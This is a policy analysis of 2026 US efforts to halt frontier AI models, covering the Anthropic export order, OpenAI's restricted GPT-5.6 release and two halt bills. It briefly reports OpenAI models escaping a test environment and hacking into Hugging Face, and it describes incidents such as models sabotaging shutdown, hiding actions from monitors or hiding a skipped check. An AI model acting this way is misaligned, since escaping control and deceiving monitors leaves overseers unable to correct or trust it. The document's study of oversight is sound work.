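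But OpenAI had started cooperating before the order against Anthropic. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had met White House officials in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20.

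OpenAI also gave a safety reason. It wrote that it was pairing GPT-5.6 with stronger safeguards and a phased release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. A company would prefer this explanation to saying it was frightened, but it may still be true.

The Anthropic order probably doesn't explain why OpenAI talked to the government, and it may not explain why OpenAI staggered the release. It more likely explains why OpenAI accepted such tight limits, though it might have done so by influencing officials rather than the company. Having just shut down one model, the White House may have felt able to ask for more, or felt that it could hardly approve a second model of similar strength without scrutiny. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they had become stricter in general.

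The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how likely an order had to seem for OpenAI to agree to a limited release. OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days, and Anthropic's controls lasted 18. If a day without general access does the same harm either way, and refusing has no other downside, OpenAI should accept the 13 days only if it puts the chance of an 18-day order above about 72 percent. That figure is too high in one respect, because withdrawing a product that customers already depend on does more harm than launching one late, and on June 26 nobody knew when Anthropic's controls would end. If an order would do three times as much harm as the delay, a 33 percent chance would be enough. OpenAI also wanted the government's goodwill, so it could have agreed even if it thought an order fairly unlikely.

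### Was it licensing?

After both episodes, some observers said that the US was now licensing AI models in practice. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

A White House official rejected reports that OpenAI had received a green light for general release, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and pointed to the June 2 order's ban on mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

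This seems right as a statement of the law on GPT-5.6. Nobody has identified a rule that required OpenAI to wait. The company could have released the model on June 26, and the government would have had to decide how to respond.

Other officials made the choice sound less voluntary. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

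Kessler, the head of the bureau that issued the June 12 letter, named both the voluntary review and the penalty for ignoring it in one answer. This is unusually direct evidence of a shadow effect, or at least of an attempt to create one, because agencies usually leave such threats unspoken, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise.

"De facto licensing" is still slightly too strong a term for OpenAI's position, which was closer to negotiating a recall than applying for a license, except that the product was not yet on sale. Under a real licensing system, a company that releases a product without permission breaks the law, and one that meets the published conditions can usually demand a license. The law did not require OpenAI to get permission, but it also gave the company no right to approval, so OpenAI had to guess how likely an order was and what would satisfy the officials.

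### Releases since the summer

In August, officials finished the review framework and discussed it with companies, but they have not published it. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts US models that anyone can download and run. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if somebody later found a safety problem.

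The government's relations with Anthropic improved. At the start of September, Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). His comment suggests that a developer's standing with the government depends partly on obedience, as well as on the safety of its models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, again in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Phased releases have become hard to interpret because they could reflect a government request, a company's wish to avoid one, or ordinary caution with a new product.

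Later that month, OpenAI pulled the next version, GPT-6.1, shortly before its planned launch, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

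OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 because of its own tests, with no public sign that the government had asked it to. This appears to support the idle-power view, since OpenAI had plenty to lose from a badly behaved model whether or not Lutnick could intervene by letter. But the government had shown in June that it would pull a model within days of its launch, so a company that finds a serious problem in September has to consider how officials would react if they found it in October.

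In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. Uncertainty about coverage could widen the shadow effect. A developer that isn't sure whether its model counts as state-of-the-art may submit it anyway, because an unnecessary review takes a few weeks, while wrongly skipping one could stop the launch altogether. But a developer that doesn't know what would trigger an order can't tell which precautions would prevent one.

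It's also hard to know how often the government has used its power since June, because "is informed" letters are private. The public learned of the first one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg later published the text. A company that received a narrower letter, or a warning that one was coming, might choose not to disclose it.

### Meta, X and Cruise

Regulators had restricted AI systems before 2026, and three of those cases show other ways that a request and an order can fit together.

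In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the company's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to wait. On June 14, less than two weeks before the planned start, Meta announced a pause and said it was disappointed. The regulator could have ordered a pause but hadn't. It had fined Meta 1.2 billion euros over a different matter the year before, and privacy campaigners had just filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta began the training in May 2025, after changing its notices and making it easier for people to object.

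X was already using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. That August, the same regulator made an urgent application to Ireland's High Court, the first time it had used that power. It told the court that X had refused its request to stop. Within days, X undertook to suspend its use of posts it had collected from EU users between May 7 and August 1. It made the undertaking permanent in September, and the court struck out the case without deciding whether the training had been legal.

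The two companies faced the same regulator and the same law within two months of each other, but Meta gave in to a request and X held out until it was in court. Part of the reason may be the size of earlier penalties, since the regulator fined Twitter, as X was then called, only 450,000 euros in 2020. The temperament of X's owner, Elon Musk, may also matter, since he fights regulators more readily than most executives do.

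Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one of them collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles opened an investigation and asked the company to halve its fleet until it was finished. Cruise agreed. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them.

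Two days after California's order, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas and Arizona, where California's regulators had no authority. It said it wanted to rebuild public trust. The order may have contributed by making other regulators more likely to act, or by leading customers and investors to think something was badly wrong. An order can therefore change what a company does outside the agency's jurisdiction, even if the company doesn't fear another order from that agency.

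| Case | First request | Answer to the request | Formal step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Halve the fleet | Agreed | Suspension of California permits two months later | Company paused driverless cars nationwide |
| Meta, 2024 | Delay AI training on Europeans' posts | Agreed | None | Training began about 11 months late, with changes |
| X, 2024 | Stop using Europeans' posts for Grok | Refused, according to the regulator | Urgent court application | Undertaking, later made permanent |
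| Anthropic, 2026 | Fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Refused, according to the government | Export license requirement the same day | Controls lifted after 18 days, with commitments |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Agreed | None known | General release after 13 days |

### Did the first order cause the second company to comply?

The Anthropic case shows that an order can take a frontier model off the market in hours, and that even a company that thinks the order is mistaken may obey at once. It provides little evidence about the effect of unused powers, because few people believed before June 12 that export law let the government switch off a model running on a US company's servers. Most export lawyers would have said the power did not exist, so Anthropic could hardly have feared it. If Anthropic's refusal happened as Sacks described, it shows that a request without an obvious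 sanction can fail, which both views of emergency powers would predict.

OpenAI is the better test, because by then everyone knew about the power. Anthropic refused officials' request before the order and OpenAI agreed to theirs after it, which fits the view that the threat of an order makes companies cooperate, but the cases also differed in other important ways. Officials wanted Anthropic to pull a product already in use, within hours, over a danger it disputed, whereas they asked OpenAI to delay an unreleased product after a month of talks. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, while OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. And Anthropic had cooperated when it had time to prepare, holding back the first Mythos model in April when no order was expected.

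OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that it feared an order, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI feared an order. A company that feared one would agree to some kind of staggered release 95 percent of the time, while a company that was already cooperating and wanted the government's goodwill might agree 80 percent of the time. Learning that OpenAI agreed should then raise the observer's estimate only to 54 percent.

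The terms are stronger evidence. Suppose a fearful company would have a 90 percent chance of accepting approval of each customer, and an unafraid one a 45 percent chance. OpenAI's acceptance should then raise the estimated probability that it was afraid from 50 to 67 percent. The order probably made OpenAI more willing to accept strict limits, but this is not certain. A memo from June showing what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused would be better evidence than any public statements.

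As long as every company submits its models for review, later releases can't show whether Commerce would act against one that didn't. That would become clear only if a developer released a model as strong as Mythos without submitting it. If Commerce then sent a letter, other companies would know that the threat was real, and if it did nothing, they would have much less reason to volunteer.

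## Whether a statutory AI halt power would work mainly through threat

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to stretch an export rule to switch off two Anthropic models. On July 23, members of the U.S. House introduced two bills that would create an explicit halt power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would therefore give the government much more bargaining power over a model that is not yet on sale than the AI Kill Switch Act would.

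Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it that month (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

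Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats are set to control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Each bill has sponsors from both parties, so either could be reintroduced, perhaps with different terms.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
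| What the government must find | An imminent catastrophic risk | That a covered incident has already occurred |
| What it covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those in internal use | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the company sells access and earned $500 million from them the year before |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Not required |
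| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| When a court can review the evidence | After a final order | As soon as there is an order |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |
| Criminal penalty | Up to 10 years in prison | None |

### What makes the FRONTIER Act a strong threat

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

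That sounds like a demanding test, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as merely "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, while the disaster itself could be years away. A model that can help someone build a weapon arguably poses such a risk from the day it has that ability. A judge might reject this reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with almost nothing to do. But the secretary could act on it for weeks before any judge had the chance, because of how the procedure works:

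1. The secretary notifies the developer and gives it an opportunity to cure the problem and to be heard. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
2. The secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
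4. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on a new finding.
5. Only now can the developer ask a federal court in Washington to review the evidence. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

A developer could go to court earlier to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional, but not that the secretary had misjudged its model. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would review the evidence. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode.

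This puts the commerce secretary in a much stronger position than the CPSC, which has to persuade a court before it can stop an imminently hazardous product. It also leaves a developer worse off than General Electric, which could refuse a clean-up order and argue its case when the EPA sued. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that disobeyed a final order could not contest the order's validity in the penalty case.

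The secretary could also issue narrow orders that apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a certain safeguard is missing. A developer may doubt that the government would switch off a model that millions of people use, but could easily believe the government would block one dangerous feature. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this range of sanctions, and mine inspectors have it too, because they can close a single tunnel.

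Other clauses weaken the threat. The secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so issuing one on a weak case would use up the only chance. Every order must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger, and the secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. These requirements would make it harder to use an order to extract unrelated promises, such as the help with future standards that Anthropic agreed to in June.

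But those limits apply only to orders. A developer that has received a notice can offer anything it likes to avoid an order, and the bill doesn't require the offer to relate to the danger. The government could therefore get more by threatening an order than by issuing one.

### Could officials still just ask?

The bill would make these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of suspending, restricting, conditioning or otherwise limiting what a developer does with its model. It would clearly rule out an export control letter based on such a risk, but it is less clear whether it would rule out a phone call asking the developer to wait.

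The wording favors the developer because the clause isn't limited to binding actions. An official who asks a company to hold back a model has the purpose of restricting it, and the request has that effect if the company agrees. A developer could also point to *Bantam Books*, in which the Supreme Court judged a commission's polite letters by what they were meant to achieve.

The remedy favors the government. The bill would make an improper action "unenforceable" and let the developer ask a court to declare it unlawful or forbid it, but a request is not enforceable anyway. The bill also provides that no other law should be read as authorizing such actions, which suggests that its drafters had legal powers in mind, since an official needs no statute to make a request. And if the bill banned requests, an official who learned of an imminent danger could not suggest a quick fix without sending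 a formal notice. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, though the text leaves plenty of room to dispute it.

The answer may matter less than it seems, because an official can avoid the clause by not mentioning imminent catastrophe. The White House seems to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of the model's general hacking ability, and a similar request would probably fall outside the clause. The bill also lets the developer, but not its customers, sue, and a developer that has agreed to wait rarely wants to.

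The clause would do more to change the threat behind a request. In July the head of Commerce's export bureau told Congress that companies knew it had tools to limit the spread of models. If the bill passed, a developer facing a warning about imminent catastrophe could ignore the export rules and ask whether the secretary had the evidence for an order. Officials might still invoke the export rules on another ground, such as one cited in the June letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model. A court would then have to decide whether imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

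### Why the Kill Switch Act is weaker before a release

The homeland security secretary could issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents, which exclude anything that happens during structured testing, include a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or escaping control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

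Suppose a developer's tests show, a week before launch, that a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. The government could threaten to stop the launch under the FRONTIER Act, but it could not do so under the Kill Switch Act because nothing has happened outside testing.

The developer might still worry about an order after the launch. If it sees a 5 percent chance of an incident, and a 50 percent chance that the government would respond with a 45-day shutdown, the chance of a shutdown is 2.5 percent and the expected loss is about one day of sales. It would therefore have little reason to delay the launch by more than about a day.

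Another gap arises because the bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model would not be covered at launch. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from it in 2025. If the phrase means the company's AI technology in general, this gap disappears, and the secretary could also close it when updating the definitions. But on either reading, the bill would not cover a company that uses its models only internally.

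The sponsors present the bill as a response to two recent incidents. Office of Rep. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news story on Lieu's website, reports that OpenAI had disclosed the escape, which involved two of its models, days earlier.

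The bill does not fit either incident well. The reported problem with Fable 5 was a way around its safeguards, with no reported deaths or large losses, so it probably would not have been a covered incident. The OpenAI models escaped during a test, and the bill excludes tests. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies, though the government could reasonably reply that breaking into another company's computers is not part of any structured test.

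After a release, the bill would give the government more leverage than one might expect from the list of disasters, because concealment and loss of control can qualify even if no one is hurt. A coding agent that hid a skipped check from a monitoring program might qualify. If such behavior is common, the secretary could often find an incident to act on. But the response must be proportionate, so a company would not expect a global shutdown over one hidden mistake, and it could challenge such an order directly in a federal appeals court.

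The bill would also require companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems. This would make the threat of a halt order more believable, because a company could no longer say it had no safe way to comply. But the company would control the shutdown mechanism, so the government would still depend on someone at the company to use it.

### What a halt would cost a developer

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day. If a halt covered models that earn half of that revenue, the company would lose about $92 million a day, or $4.2 billion over 45 days.

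It would lose less if customers switched to its older models. If they kept spending 60 percent of the money that way, the loss would fall to about $1.7 billion. It could also lose more, because some customers would move to a rival and stay there. (Revenue isn't profit, but a developer that has rented computing power under long contracts can't save much by leaving it idle.)

The civil penalties would be much smaller than the $4.2 billion that the company would keep by disobeying an order for 45 days. At $10 million a day, they would total $450 million, about a ninth of that amount. At the Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day, they would total $900 million, about a fifth. A company that cared only about money might keep selling its model and pay the penalties. The FRONTIER Act's penalty applies to each violation, so a court might count several in one day, but a company could hope that it wouldn't.

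The government would therefore have to rely on injunctions and criminal liability to make developers obey. If the Justice Department showed that a developer had broken an order under the FRONTIER Act, or was about to, the judge would have to issue an injunction, and anyone who disobeyed it could be punished for contempt. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years, a penalty that a chief executive can't pass on to shareholders. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, so the government would have to ask a court for help if a company chose to pay the fines instead of obeying.

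The length of a halt affects bargaining more than the fine does. The earlier estimate of when OpenAI should accept a 13-day delay assumed an 18-day halt. The next table extends that estimate to longer halts by dividing 13 days by the length of each halt, and uses Anthropic's revenue to indicate the money involved.

| Halt that the developer fears | Revenue at stake at $92 million a day | Chance of an order that would justify a 13-day delay |
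|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | $1.7 billion | 72 percent |
| 45 days, the longest provisional order | $4.2 billion | 29 percent |
| 135 days, with one final order added | $12.5 billion | 10 percent |

The FRONTIER Act could therefore get a developer to wait even if an order seemed fairly unlikely. These percentages are as rough as the earlier one. A developer might also expect the secretary to lift an order early, as Commerce did in June.

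### Why AI developers might give in early

There are very few frontier developers. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described it as covering "only the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Officials could know every large AI developer well, whereas the FDA has to follow thousands of food companies and gives most of them little attention. Each AI developer would also hear within hours about any public order against another. Shimshack and Ward found that one fine changed how paper mills across a state behaved, even though the managers of those mills had much less reason to watch one another.

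The same companies also come back to officials every few months with a new model. OpenAI released three between July and November 2026. A developer that misled officials in July would need their patience again by September. This repeated contact closely resembles the situation in Harrington's model. It also lets the government reward cooperation, since a cooperative developer can hope for a quicker review next time.

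Delay is unusually expensive for a developer because a new model may lead the market for only a few months, and a 45-day halt could use up much of that time. A reactor's owner also loses money during a shutdown, but can sell electricity at much the same price afterward.

Reputational risk probably has the same effect. A bank or hospital would hesitate to build its systems around a model that the government might switch off. GE complained that orders hurt a company's share price and brand before any judge hears the case, and AI developers need investors at least as much as GE did. Still, a finding that a model is dangerously capable is also evidence to customers that it is capable, so some of them might come back as soon as the order ended.

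### Where a threat would do little

A developer can use its most powerful model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Suppose officials have a 20 percent chance of learning about a dangerous internal use, and would issue an order in 60 percent of the cases they discover. The chance of an order is then 12 percent, compared with 60 percent for a public launch, which officials would always know about. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use and would require developers to report some dangers from it. In July, the public learned of the OpenAI escape partly because the models had broken into another company, which had its own reasons to report it. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, they might have attracted no attention.

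Threats also stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and run it. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with it, and would apply to modified versions of the model, but it would not remove copies from thousands of other people's computers. The threat therefore has to work before publication. Officials may not get the chance to make it by then, because the White House's current review exempts US models that anyone can download.

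Foreign competition also weakens the threat. If a halt would help a Chinese developer catch up, the order would hurt the government too, and the American company knows this. In the bargaining model, this makes seeking an order more burdensome for officials, so they will settle for less. The FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers that do business in the US, but an order against one might be as hard to enforce as an order against the water heater companies in Ningbo and Changsha.

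A developer also knows far more about its model than the government does. The NRC could shut down a reactor if it lacked assurance that the plant was safe, but the commerce secretary would have to find a risk, and most of the evidence sits on the developer's computers. A developer that knows the government's evidence is weak has less to fear. It can also offer a fix that sounds better than it is, as FirstEnergy did with its "dedicated" operator at Davis-Besse.

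To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an auditor would have access to records and unredacted material "at any time" and would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This could make a threat against those companies much more believable. But the requirement applies only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company could train a dangerous model without such an auditor.

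Some dangers would also develop faster than any negotiation. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's AI safety law is an inadequate national model, partly because it has no emergency response even though the field moves quickly. The June order reached Anthropic less than a day after Amazon's warning. That is remarkably fast for a government, but a hacking system could do serious damage in an afternoon.

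If a model has escaped its developer's control, threatening the company's executives with fines or prison may achieve nothing, because they can no longer stop the model. The threat could only help earlier, by giving them a reason to test the model more carefully, restrict its access or keep a working shutdown system.

### When the government would need an order

The FRONTIER Act would probably work mainly through threat when one of the largest developers is preparing a public launch. Officials would know about the model, the developer would have billions of dollars to lose, and both sides would have time to talk. The secretary would also issue few orders, because the Act normally requires giving the developer a chance to fix the problem first. A formal notice might make an order unnecessary, as it did with USPlabs.

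The government would have to issue an order, not just threaten one, if the developer had little to lose. A start-up could train a model above the bill's computing threshold before earning much revenue, and its investors might prefer a gamble to a slow failure. A 45-day halt would cost such a company few sales, so a threat to its income would have little effect. The possibility of prison might still persuade its executives, but the government couldn't count on that.

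A halt power might need to be used early to show that it is real. There are so few developers that if one refused and the government did nothing, all the others would notice and might conclude that the government was bluffing. But a secretary who rushed into a weak case could lose in court, which would weaken the threat more than issuing no order. A narrow order backed by strong evidence would be a safer start than a full shutdown.

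If several developers had models with the same dangerous ability, each might refuse to hold back unless its rivals did too. Segerson and Miceli found this problem with threats against a whole industry. Orders could stop all the developers at once, although the secretary would have to justify each order separately. Some developers might welcome an order, because it would protect them from losing customers to a less careful competitor.

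An agreement also binds only the company that makes it. If a cloud provider or business partner is also running the model, the developer may be unable to stop the model just by keeping its own promise. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone else who knew about the order and kept working with the developer on what it prohibits.

When people could be hurt within hours, the government should not wait to find out whether the developer will agree. It can issue the order without notice and let the developer propose a fix while the model is off. The Kill Switch Act would be most useful in this situation. By the time it applied, something would already have gone wrong, and the company might want to shut the system down as much as the government did.

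## How to make threatened powers visible and guard against capture

Disclosure rules usually apply to orders. Anyone can look up the one food recall order that the FDA has issued, but a phone call that persuades a company to hold back a product may leave no public trace. If a power to halt AI models works mainly by threat, most of its effects will come from such calls and from letters, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether officials asked for too little, demanded something unrelated to safety, or treated one company better than another. The two halt bills in Congress would do little to change this.

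### A warning on Monday, a withdrawal on Friday

Imagine that one of the largest AI developers sells a model to a few hundred businesses. On Monday the Commerce Department formally notifies the company that tests suggest the model can help someone design a dangerous virus, and that an order may follow. By Friday the company has withdrawn the model and told its customers that it is working on reliability.

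Under the FRONTIER Act, the notice would give the company a chance to cure, and the withdrawal would probably count as a cure, so there would be no order. The commerce secretary would have to publish every final order, renewal and rescission. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days and a report at least twice a year. None of these duties expressly covers a notice that ends in a cure. The twice-yearly report must describe "the exercise of authority under this section", which could include notices, but the items the bill lists are orders, hearings, court cases and changes to testing methods. The secretary could therefore probably avoid disclosing Monday's notice.

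A careful reader might still learn something months later from the developer's outside auditor, who would have to write a report at least every six months. The company would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The report might mention the virus problem, but it wouldn't have to mention the notice. If the company had dropped the model before launch, it wouldn't have to publish the risk report that the bill requires for each new release.

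The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident, so suppose instead that the model hid its actions from a monitoring program. The company would then have 15 days to report this to the homeland security secretary. The bill exempts nonpublic information in the report from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Congress would get a report and users would get a notice only if the secretary issued an order. If the company withdrew the model on Friday, nobody outside the company and the department would have to be told why.

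| How the case ends | Who must learn of it under the FRONTIER Act | Who must learn of it under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdraws the model after a warning | Nobody, expressly | The department, through the incident report |
| A provisional order lapses | Four congressional committees | The bill has no such orders |
| The secretary issues a full order | The committees and the public, with redactions | Congress and, where practicable, users |

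Customers would notice that the model was gone, and one of them might talk to a reporter. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new disclosure or incident-reporting duties on developers, which could otherwise fill some of the gap in information. State attorneys general could instead sign up to receive some of the confidential federal reports.

### The unpublished review framework

The federal review of new models already works this way. Officials finished its rules by the August 1 deadline but have not published them.

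The June executive order classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold at which a model is covered, but not the framework that sets out how the review works, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. When Axios asked about the final version, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

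On August 4, officials showed the framework to invited companies. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nobody could scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even the companies that have seen the rules rely largely on memory.

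Most of what the public knows comes from people at that meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities or the national security risks that trigger a review of a closed model. Models under review stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Several offices take part, so no single agency is responsible. The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

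The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on September 1. The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed it only "very partly". Then on October 30 it refused to release any of another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These were:

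- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31
- a May draft of an executive order, which the government identified as its record on the program's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on the refusal.

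The government cites a national security exemption as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. That exemption covers only classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or somebody may have classified the document later. US rules allow a document to be classified even after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to be personally involved.

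The government has good reasons to keep some of the system secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and hackers could learn which abilities the government doesn't check. A list of trusted partners would show attackers who has early access to a powerful model. The government also says it drew the partners' names from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence.

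These reasons don't really explain why a company can't look up how to submit a model, who will decide, or how to object. The FDA publishes its recall procedure and the kinds of evidence it considers, and this doesn't seem to have helped food companies evade recalls. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

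Secrecy may make the review less effective. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Protect Democracy objects that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out can't find out why. Fortune (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats were still asking for answers in October.

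Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Complaint* (2026), contrasts this secrecy with the disclosure that followed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents involved. Detailed disclosure of a serious AI incident is therefore possible, but OpenAI chose to disclose, and did so after another company already knew about the break-in. A developer might choose differently if only it and the government knew.

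### Reports that count requests

The easiest remedy is to require officials to report their requests as well as their orders. The FDA's annual reports to Congress already list formal recall letters, such as the one to USPlabs. A similar report on AI could give the date of each request, the danger, what officials asked for, what the developer did in response and how long that took.

Reporting the outcome of each request would help settle whether a low number of orders is a good sign. Suppose two agencies each made 40 requests and issued one order in five years. At the first agency, 39 companies fully agreed and one received the order. At the second, ten agreed, the agency gave up on 29, and one received the order. A report that counted only orders would make the two agencies look identical.

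If the law covered only formal notices, officials would probably avoid it by phoning instead of writing. Congress could have it cover any communication meant to make a developer delay, restrict or withdraw a model, and require the official and the company each to log it. Logs from both sides on June 12 would have shown whether Anthropic had hours to fix Fable 5 or only 90 minutes, as it claims.

Anonymous figures would also be less useful for AI than for food. If a report mentioned that one developer had delayed a model with strong hacking abilities in June, people in the industry would know which developer it was. The public might learn almost nothing from a report vague enough to prevent this. Congress would probably have to choose between naming companies after a delay and accepting reports with very little detail.

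### The CPSC's limits on naming companies

Congress should be careful about how much control it gives companies over disclosure. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally requires the CPSC to notify a manufacturer at least 15 days before it releases information that identifies the company. The agency must let the company comment and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. If the company objects, the agency must notify it again before publishing, and the company can sue.

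The law protects information that companies submit about their own product defects even more strongly. The CPSC can generally release this information only if the company agrees or the agency has opened a formal case, accepted a settlement or found that public safety requires disclosure. Once the agency files an imminent-hazard suit, it can release information about the product much more easily. So the public's access depends heavily on whether the agency has taken formal action, even when the danger is the same.

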